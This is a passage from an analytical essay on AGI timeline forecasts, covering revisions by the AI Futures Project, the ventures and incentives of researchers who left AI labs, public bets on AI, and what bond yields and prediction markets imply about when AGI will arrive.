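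Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him almost the same date for the arrival of the Automated Coder. He had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement may partly reflect what he already believed. The team members themselves wrote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

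They also clarified in August that their dates are based on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of them had already been assuming this, but for anyone who hadn't, the clarification would move the date earlier without any new evidence about AI.

The largest change came on 10 November, after METR published its study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the pace at about twice what it had been, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, although Anthropic redacted some of METR's report.

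*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the speed-up to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates on the team, had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

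They used several methods to reach this conclusion. The simplest extrapolates recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Extending a chart of how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028. The team also kept only the simulated futures from its existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027.

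That last date assumes that METR's estimate is right. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Someone who trusted the model completely should think the speed-up was probably real only if METR's report was at least 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one. The low end of METR's range implies a contribution from AI of only about 1.24, which would be much easier to reconcile with the model.

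The team was right not to trust its model too much, since the model was less than a year old and relied on many guesses. The team looked into why the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. A forecaster whose model has just failed has good reason to change his mind, but also reason to be less sure of the new dates. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

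In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasters should move their dates earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting and should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. If he is right, the project's timelines were too long in the summer and may have become slightly too short in November.

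### How well has *AI 2027* held up?

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

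Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their own predictions, so they can choose what to count. In February, averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they led with a less flattering figure based on categories because they thought it more informative. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. The August grades left out some expired predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. That makes sense for measuring how fast AI is advancing now, but it removed one of their worst misses, so the February and August figures aren't strictly comparable.

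They also graded their time-horizon prediction against two curves. Progress was at 66% of the speed shown on the mistaken graph, but at 104% of the speed of a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario. The 104% figure is a better test of the model, while the 66% figure is a better test of what people who saw the graph on social media had been led to expect.

One critic objected that the 65% relied too much on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The project itself estimated that AI was providing only 17% of the predicted speed-up to software research, arguably the most important measure in a scenario about AI that improves itself. The project defended its figure by saying that the leading labs' revenue had since overtaken the scenario, which suggests that customers were finding AI useful. By November, METR's estimate of AI's contribution to overall progress was ahead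 of the scenario. Much of that change is presumably real, but some of it may come from better measurement, because METR had much better information about Anthropic than the project had in February.

Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion was a year later than the scenario's date. Counting to the middle of each year, the scenario allowed about 27 months and he allowed about 39, so steady progress at 69% of the scenario's speed would have matched his median. The project estimated the actual speed at 65% in February and 75% in July. Progress may not be steady, but by this measure he did well and his later move to 2030 looks like an overcorrection.

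Grades for 2025 still don't show when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. But two people can predict the same scores for next year and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, if one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what makes human work difficult.

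### Do incentives explain the forecasts?

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later. If the project's forecasts simply followed its need for attention and money, its dates should have moved earlier or stayed where they were. He made most of the change after *AI 2027* had made him famous for an early date, and newspapers reported it as a retreat. He may have gained a reputation for changing his mind when the evidence changes, which he would deserve if that was why he did it, but it is hard to see what else he gained.

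The team also changed its dates at about the times one would expect if it was following the evidence, moving them later when progress fell behind the scenario and earlier when METR measured faster progress. Forecasters with no stake in the project, such as those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had also raised their expectations by the spring of 2026.

None of this rules out a consistent bias in the forecasts. Suppose the evidence supports a median of 2033, then 2036, then 2034, and a forecaster always subtracts three years. He will publish 2030, 2033 and 2031. His dates move later and earlier with the evidence, and by the right amounts, but each is three years too early.

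The staff may share such a bias for reasons that have little to do with money. Lifland's AGI median was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought they tended to be biased or selected towards short timelines. It was 2038 by January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the last change, but he thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. That could be sensible if those people knew more than he did, but it could also make a group of friends more confident than their evidence justifies.

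Kokotajlo and Lifland work for the same organisation and depend on the same donors, but in January 2026 their median forecasts for AGI were four years apart, which is some evidence that money didn't strongly affect them. By November, they agreed that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This convergence could be due to METR's report, which gave everyone on the team the same large piece of new evidence, rather than to pressure from donors.

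Incentives may have affected how the project publicised its forecasts more than the forecasts themselves. When Kokotajlo's median reached the end of 2029 in August 2025, he mentioned it in a social media post about a conversation with another researcher and referred readers to that researcher's footnote. When the project published much earlier dates in November 2026, it did so in a long post with bold type and a call for a pause. But it also gave a full post to the later dates it published in December 2025, and it now plans to publish updates every quarter, which makes it harder to announce only the changes that suit it.

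The November forecast is unusually easy to check, because the project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher within about 14 months. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be some evidence that the project's dates are too early. A forecaster who gave it a 60% chance of arriving in time would have given a miss 40%, and one who gave it 20% would have given a miss 80%, so a miss would favor the second forecaster by only a factor of two. The project also assumes that nobody will substantially slow AI development on purpose, yet it is asking governments and companies to slow it. If they do, we may never find out whether the forecast was right.

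## Do researchers with other timelines start the same kinds of ventures?

Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo became well known partly because of their beliefs about AI, so we can't learn from them alone whether such beliefs make people more likely to start ventures. Founding a venture is evidence of a belief only if people without the belief do it less often. We therefore need to compare these three with others who left leading AI labs, including some who expected AGI soon but founded nothing.

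The table covers eight of them. The sample is skewed toward famous researchers, because they raise money more easily and more people ask them for their timelines. Each sum is the first large amount the venture reported raising.

| Who left, and which lab | What they did next | First funding | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic, 2021 | $124 million | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 (said in January 2025) |
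| Mira Murati, OpenAI | Founded Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | $2 billion | AI able to do any human job within 10 years (October 2023) |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | Founded AMI Labs, 2025 | $1.03 billion | AGI at least 5 to 6 years away (December 2024) |
| David Silver, Google DeepMind | Founded Ineffable Intelligence, 2025–26 | $1.1 billion | No stated timeline |
| Liam Fedus, OpenAI | Co-founded Periodic Labs, 2025 | $300 million | No stated timeline |
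| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Founded the nonprofit AVERI, 2026 | $7.5 million | AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years (soon after leaving in 2024) |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Joined Anthropic, 2024 | – | Superintelligence could arrive this decade (July 2023) |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | Warned the public about AI, 2023 | – | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years (May 2023) |

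These dates are hard to compare. Murati gave hers on stage with Sam Altman while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Say AI Will Be Able to Do Any Job*. Amodei gave his date four years after founding Anthropic in 2021, so it isn't evidence of what he expected then. LeCun gave only the earliest date he thought plausible, and his median estimate could be much later.

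### A billion dollars for doubting language models

LeCun is the most useful comparison because he founded his company, AMI Labs, on the view that the leading labs are using the wrong method. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. AMI Labs is developing "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves instead of which word comes next.

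Investors funded him anyway. Before launching, AMI planned to raise €500 million. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, according to the Chinese news site DoNews.

Other new labs have raised similar sums, but the amounts don't indicate their founders' timelines. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, the largest seed round ever in Europe. SSI had raised $1 billion at the same valuation in 2024. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes another lab with no product, which raised $1 billion in nine months at a $6 billion valuation. Sutskever expects to wait 5 to 20 years, LeCun said at least 5 or 6, and Silver has given no date.

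LeCun's earliest date is also close to Sutskever's. LeCun's is five to six years from December 2024, or the end of 2029 or 2030, and Sutskever's is five years from his November 2025 interview, or late 2030. LeCun thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence but doubts a particular method. Someone who thought AGI was impossible would presumably have founded neither company. So raising money for this kind of research may indicate that founders think AGI is possible, but it is a poor guide to when they expect it.

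Several other founders also think the main method is missing something. Silver is relying on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls his company an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning one opposed to large language models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

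Like SSI, labs that start again with a different method are, if anything, slight evidence against the shortest timelines.

AMI's backers, like SSI's, can invest even if they think the company will probably fail. A stake in AMI is also insurance, because it would do best if language models stalled and shares in the other labs fell.

### Stakes in later dates

LeCun now has the opposite conflict of interest from Aschenbrenner's. He has raised a billion dollars for AMI to replace language models, and the company would probably have lost if those models led to AGI by 2028. He was already saying in December 2023 that superintelligence would not come soon, so AMI can't have caused his doubts, but it does make them harder to give up. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", a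 criticism that now applies to him too, and that Amodei was "completely deluded".

Thinking Machines sells tools for customizing AI models, so it has a commercial reason to stress what AI can't do without people. The company's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* makes a reasonable case that most productive knowledge is local, hard to write down and constantly changing, so AI needs continuing help from the people who have it. It treats chess and mathematics as exceptions because their goals are fixed and their rules are open to everyone.

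In 2023, while at OpenAI, Murati said AI would be able to do any human job within ten years. This is consistent with the company's argument, because AI might be capable of a job and still do it better with a person's help. But someone who had read only the 2026 essay would probably guess that she expected it to take longer.

If founders' stakes can bias their statements in either direction, averaging many founders' views won't necessarily remove the bias, because the average would depend on how many of them had bet on each method.

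### Short timelines without a venture

Leike and Sutskever are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. They led OpenAI's superalignment team together, and when they announced it in July 2023 they jointly wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade. Both left in the same week in May 2024. Sutskever then founded a company, and Leike joined Anthropic.

Sutskever and Leike had the same public timelines, so something else must explain why Sutskever started a company and Leike joined an existing lab. Sutskever was much more famous, which made it easier to raise a billion dollars. Leike's choice may even be the more natural one for a safety researcher who thinks superintelligence might be only a few years away, because work can start sooner at a lab that already has the models and computers.

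Hinton said he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He gave a timeline of 5 to 20 years, the same range his former student Sutskever gave two and a half years later. Hinton was 75 and may not have wanted to run a company whatever his timeline, though LeCun was 65 when he started AMI.

Many more people with short timelines may have kept their jobs. Forlini reports a widely shared post in which Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, claimed that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But Coxon was describing other people's views, and believing that something *could* happen by 2030 is weaker than expecting it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AI industry staff also seldom differed much from other experts, although few of them came from the top labs.

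We can't learn anything from founders' timelines without knowing how common those timelines are among researchers who stay. Suppose 600 of 1,000 lab researchers expect AGI by 2030, and 20 of the 1,000 found ventures, 12 of whom expect AGI by 2030. Most founders would then have short timelines, but founding a venture would be no evidence of having them, because 2% of researchers with short timelines (12 of 600) and 2% of the others (8 of 400) found ventures.

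If only 200 of the 1,000 researchers held this belief, the same 12 founders would make up 6% of believers, while founders would make up 1% of everyone else. Believers would then be six times as likely as other researchers to found a venture. Outsiders hear far more from founders than from researchers who stay, so they can't easily tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Does the form of the venture say more?

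A venture's form might be better evidence of its founder's beliefs than the amount it raises, because some forms appeal less to people who only want money or attention.

A founder could run a lab without products, as SSI does, whether they expect AGI soon or doubt that it is near. They may think there is too little time to spend any on customers, or that their research is years from producing anything to sell. When LeCun left Meta, DoNews reported that he would concentrate on long-term exploration away from large language models.

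Thinking Machines chose to offer products. It runs a platform for customizing models, and in July 2026 it released a model that anyone can download and adapt, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Ten years from Murati's statement is October 2033, well inside Sutskever's range. So two former OpenAI executives with overlapping timelines made opposite choices about products, perhaps because they want to build different things. Kahn writes that the new labs' stated mission is to create superintelligence, but Thinking Machines describes its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment".

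Fedus's company, Periodic Labs, is harder to classify. It aims to use AI to propose scientific experiments and robots to carry them out, starting with the search for new materials. An AI scientist as good as the best human ones would be close to AGI, but a much more limited system could still discover a valuable material, so investors can back the company without a view on AGI.

Nobody else in the table started a hedge fund. But LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, has joined a venture capital fund, 224 Ventures. It has over $100 million and invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in young AI companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*. Another partner, Oriol Vinyals, co-leads work on Google's Gemini language models.

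A fund's investments are probably better evidence of its founder's timeline than the fact that he started a fund. A new company can take ten years to repay its investors, so someone who expected AGI to transform the economy in three would have reason to prefer shares that are easy to sell. Aschenbrenner gave a similar reason for choosing a hedge fund, which is modest evidence that he was sincere about his timeline in 2024.

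Charities seem to reveal the most about their founders' beliefs. Brundage had advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for AGI. His nonprofit, AVERI, promotes independent audits of AI companies. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, less than 1% of Ineffable's first round. The AI Futures Project is similarly small. The founders of both expected AGI within a few years and started nonprofits, which would not make them rich.

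But that is only two charities. If half the people leaving AI labs had short timelines, and timelines had no effect on who founded charities, both founders would have short timelines one time in four. Whether someone founds a charity may also depend more on how dangerous they think AI is than on how soon they expect AGI. Someone with long timelines could still found an auditing charity, because companies already use AI that would benefit from an audit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, when its founders, including Sutskever, wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

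### The ventures that failed to start

Every venture in the table raised money, which is partly why people have heard of it. Researchers who fail to raise money and go back to salaried jobs rarely announce it.

In July 2026 a new investment firm, Extelligence Invest, named Yann LeCun as a partner, then scrapped its fund within eight hours over undisclosed "exclusive relationships" (Dina, 2026, *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours*). About three weeks later he was at 224 Ventures. The collapse made the news because LeCun is famous, and there would probably be no public record if an unknown researcher's fund had collapsed that quickly.

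If failed attempts to start ventures go unrecorded, a belief can look more closely linked to founding than it is. Suppose 100 researchers who expect AGI by 2030 and 100 who don't all try to start companies. Investors back 30 of the first group and 15 of the second, because an early date makes a more exciting pitch. Founders who expect AGI by 2030 would then outnumber the others two to one, although both groups were equally willing to start a company. The bias could also run the other way if investors who already own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic want something different.

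Successful fundraising can also hide trouble inside a company. Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of Thinking Machines' team had left by November 2026, some of them for Meta. In a list of founders and funding rounds, the company would still count as one commitment, as it did in 2025.

### The funding boom

Thinking Machines' valuation rose while people were leaving the company. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of more than $10 billion, and in November 2026 it sought to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written news item. The item also reports that earlier talks at a $50 billion valuation broke down.

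The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported a new round of at least $1 billion, then one of $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) attributes the details to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. Nvidia has now backed SSI, whose founder thinks current methods will gradually stop yielding progress, and AMI, whose founder thinks they are already a dead end. It also sells chips to the labs that rely on those methods.

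Well-known researchers risk little by leaving a lab in a market like this. Suppose a founder would have earned $50 million by staying in his old job for five years, but instead owns a fifth of a company that investors value at $5 billion. His shares are worth $1 billion on paper, so leaving pays, on average, if he has more than a 5% chance of eventually selling them at that price. He can believe his chances are that good without an opinion about when AGI will arrive.

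Anthropic's founders took a bigger risk, because they left OpenAI before ChatGPT existed. Their first round in 2021 was about a ninth the size of Ineffable's. Founding an AI lab then was better evidence of conviction than it is now, but not necessarily of conviction about when AGI would arrive. Several of them had worked on GPT-3 and on the research showing that language models improve predictably with scale, and they had come to disagree with OpenAI about safety. Someone could have joined them because of the scaling research or the disagreement about safety, whether they expected AGI in 2027 or 2045.

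The timing of the newer ventures also suggests that money mattered more than timelines. Murati, Fedus and LeCun all launched companies in 2025, and an associate of Silver's registered Ineffable that November. That same year, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to about 2030. If people were leaving mainly because they thought AGI was getting closer, few new labs should have started in 2025.

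This is only suggestive, since Kokotajlo's dates may not match what people inside the labs thought. Longer timelines could even have encouraged LeCun and Silver, because a new method needs time to catch up. But Kahn describes a generation of labs founded within about two years by people who disagree about how to build advanced AI and, where they have given a view, about when it will arrive. These founders clearly all had access to investors willing to fund a famous researcher's next idea.

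## What would test timeline beliefs better than founding a venture?

When money is this easy to raise, a famous researcher can start a lab whatever he believes about when AGI will arrive. A better test of his timeline would pay him only if AGI arrived by the date he named, and would include a rule for deciding whether it had. Founding a venture is a worse test because the founder can sell shares at a profit without AGI arriving, and nobody has agreed, for example, on a date by which Safe Superintelligence will have failed.

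A bet can have a fixed date and a fixed rule for settling it, but ordinary bets don't test these beliefs well because sincere believers have good reason to refuse them. Someone who gives AI an even chance of killing everyone by 2030 could only lose an even $100 bet on it, since he would be dead if he were right. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich has a milder version of the same problem, because he would win the money when he least needed it.

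### Paying the believer first

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will destroy humanity, found a partial solution in January 2017. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The upfront payment lets Yudkowsky use the money before any such disaster. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan announced a second bet on the same terms, paying Greg Colbourn $250.

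Repaying double combines a bet at even odds with a 13-year loan. If Yudkowsky can earn 4% a year above inflation, his $100 will grow to about $167 by 2030. He would then expect to come out ahead on average if he puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%.

Colbourn took a bigger risk in 2024. Another sceptic gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn promised to pay €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. With the same 4% return, the deal makes sense for Colbourn only if he puts the chance of catastrophe by then above about 42% or thinks the campaign urgently needs money.

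Kokotajlo is the only one of the three founders known to have bet on his timeline. He accepted $1,000 from another forum user and agreed to pay back $1,100 plus inflation if there is no AGI by mid-2030. He had at least five years to repay, so he would profit even without AGI if he could earn 4% a year above inflation, and someone who only pretended to expect AGI could also have accepted the bet for that reason.

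Kokotajlo later wrote that he had made several such bets, worth about $1,000 in total, and that this hadn't been rational because he was "just doing it to prove" his seriousness. He was reluctant when someone proposed €10,000 bets on superintelligence, because he values money before AGI much more than money after it. He would accept money up front, but thought an ordinary loan would be cheaper. He had already put off repaying his family's student loan and financed a car for as long as he could.

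One weakness of prepaid bets is that the sceptic has to lend money to someone who doesn't expect to pay it back, so he will want either a small bet or a high return. A bank that knows nothing about the borrower's views on AI will usually offer better terms.

### Public bets and their terms

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, made a bet that December with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Seven are tasks like following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Even if AI can do the first seven, Brundage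 needs at least one of these three to win.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which would be a good bet only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. However, both men promised to give their stakes to charity whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. Brundage risks some embarrassment if he loses, but no extra money. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). AI has improved so much since then that this figure is of little use now.

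A bet from August 2026 involves more money and has stricter rules. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The parties chose an official data series and excluded recoveries from recessions. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

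| Who is betting on AI | What has to happen | Terms | Break-even probability | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI ends the world | Gets $100, repays $200 | 17% | January 2030 |
| Colbourn | He and his heirs are dead | PauseAI gets €10,000, he repays €20,000 | 42% | End of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | Gets $1,000, repays $1,100 | None | Mid-2030 |
| Brundage | AI can do 8 of 10 tasks | Stakes $20,000 to win $2,000 | 91% | End of 2027 |
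| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | 15% growth in a year | Stake $60,000 to win $240,000 | 20% | Early 2034 |

All five bets were still open in early December 2026. The fourth column gives the lowest probability of winning at which the person betting on AI should expect to break even, assuming that money received early earns 4% above inflation and that a dollar is worth the same to him whoever wins. The second assumption is doubtful for the growth bet. If 15% annual economic growth made a dollar worth half as much to MacAskill's side, their break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%.

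The growth bet is easy to settle but isn't quite a bet on AGI, because AI could do all human cognitive work while shortages of electricity, factories or permits kept growth at 8%. A bet on AGI itself needs somebody to judge whether it has arrived, as Kokotajlo's does. The judge can be one of the parties. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether it plausibly has.

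One side has already conceded at least one well-known bet about timelines. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, they offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would happen before 2026. The milestones included scoring above 80% on every part of a broad exam called MMLU, scoring above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a training run on $1 billion of hardware. Barnett conceded in 2023, more than two years before the deadline. He explained on Manifold that his timelines had been too long, but also that he hadn't checked where existing trends would lead.

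He lost partly because AI advanced faster than he expected and partly because he chose milestones that were already likely. Three years after the offer, AI had met the exam and mathematics milestones but not two that depended on events outside of tests. People who thought AI would soon do well in exams could have won the bet without expecting AGI soon.

Marcus has also tried to bet against Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged his optimism about AGI. Musk later predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor was willing to raise the stake to $10 million. Neither offer became a bet. Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubted his own forecast, because $10 million is trivial to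 him and accepting would have given a critic a lot of publicity.

### What interest rates could show

If many people expected AGI soon, they would borrow more or save less, as Kokotajlo did. This should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether people expect riches or extinction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using these rates to find out what financial markets expect.

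The simplest version of the argument uses a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, and g is how fast people's consumption grows. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which rises with the risk of extinction, and σ measures how willing they are to consume more in some years than in others. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, close to the real rate in rich countries. Growth of 30%, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. With 1% growth and a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 7%.

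When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it, but we can't determine which from their argument.

Low rates are also compatible with investors taking early AGI fairly seriously. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% in ten years and stay there. A 30-year bond would be almost worthless to them in that future, because they would already be so rich when it paid out, so they would pay about 10% less for it today. Over 30 years, that discount raises the bond's yield only from 2% to about 2.4%, and even a 50% chance would raise it only to about 4.3%. Rates of 2% are good evidence that most investors weren't confident of explosive growth, but rates would be much the same if investors gave it a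 5% chance.

Other objections concern the theory. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI invents enough new things worth buying, an extra dollar could stay valuable even to very rich people, who would then have no reason to save less. Uncertainty can also make people save more as a precaution.

In two papers, the economist Caleb Maresca models how expecting transformative AI could affect interest rates, with opposite results. The interest rate can reach 16% in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, but it falls in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* because workers who can't invest in risky assets save heavily before they lose their wages. Blockworks quotes him as saying the papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If so, someone who saw only the interest rate couldn't work out what investors believed about AI.

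*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a revision of their 2025 paper *Pricing Transformative AI*, has since examined bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when labs released new models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect AGI sooner. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields would rise in that case, unless the releases also made investors less worried about extinction or more uncertain about growth.

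One possible explanation is that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* describes work by Howard Kung and James Paron on this idea. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but economists don't yet know how to infer an AGI arrival date from their reaction.

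Forecasts and spending decisions suggest different expectations. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that the median forecast for annual productivity growth over ten years, in a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters, rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026, still far below 30%. But in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and may double that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The firms clearly expect AI to earn them a lot of money, but as with Aschenbrenner's fund, that doesn't require AGI.

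### Scoring many forecasts

Anyone can score a forecaster who states probabilities, without interpreting bond prices. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how this could work for AI. It names two tasks in each of five areas, such as video games and mathematics: one that it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance. If AI does four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones, eight forecasts will each score 0.04 and two will each score 0.64, for an average of 0.16. If AI does all ten tasks, the average will be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.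 The forecaster would then have good reason to think his timelines were too long.

AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so a single forecast of its date can't show much about skill. Suppose AI milestones of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always gives them a 70% chance while another always gives them 50%. If one milestone happens, that favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.4. If they forecast 30 milestones and 21 happen, the factor is about 12. The evidence would be weaker in practice because AI milestones tend to happen together, and a single breakthrough could bring ten of them.

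The milestones must also be ones that people with different timelines disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks show.

Kokotajlo and Erdil once came up with a better test over dinner. Kokotajlo doesn't program but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He expected AI assistants to be able to build and run most of them for him within four years, while Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15. They agreed that whoever turned out to be wrong would move towards the other's view. By late 2026 AI agents could do much of this work, so Erdil should probably have moved some way towards Kokotajlo. But "most of these ideas" is vague, and the test would have been better if they had listed twenty experiments in advance and chosen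 somebody else to judge.

### What prediction platforms mean by AGI

Metaculus asks forecasters when two kinds of general AI will arrive. The easier question requires a "weakly general" system to pass a few tests of conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and video games. The harder one requires a system to show broader knowledge, pass a longer conversation test, write programs and direct a robot to assemble a model car. In July 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the first question and November 2030 for the second.

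A month earlier, the median for the weakly general system had been June 2028, according to Metaculus, so it shifted by more than nine months in about one month. Forecasters may have learned something important in that time, but new participants and disputes over a rule can also shift a median. Anyone using these dates therefore needs to check the question's wording and history.

Neither question matches this field's usual idea of AGI very well. An AI could run a company but fail the harder test because it couldn't assemble the model car. Another could pass every part of the easier test and still be unable to do most office jobs.

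Traders on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* bet instead on whether a lab will officially announce that it has achieved AGI before 2027. In March 2026, they gave OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind each a 10% to 12% chance. An announcement is easy to verify, but a company could make one early for publicity or stay silent after succeeding.

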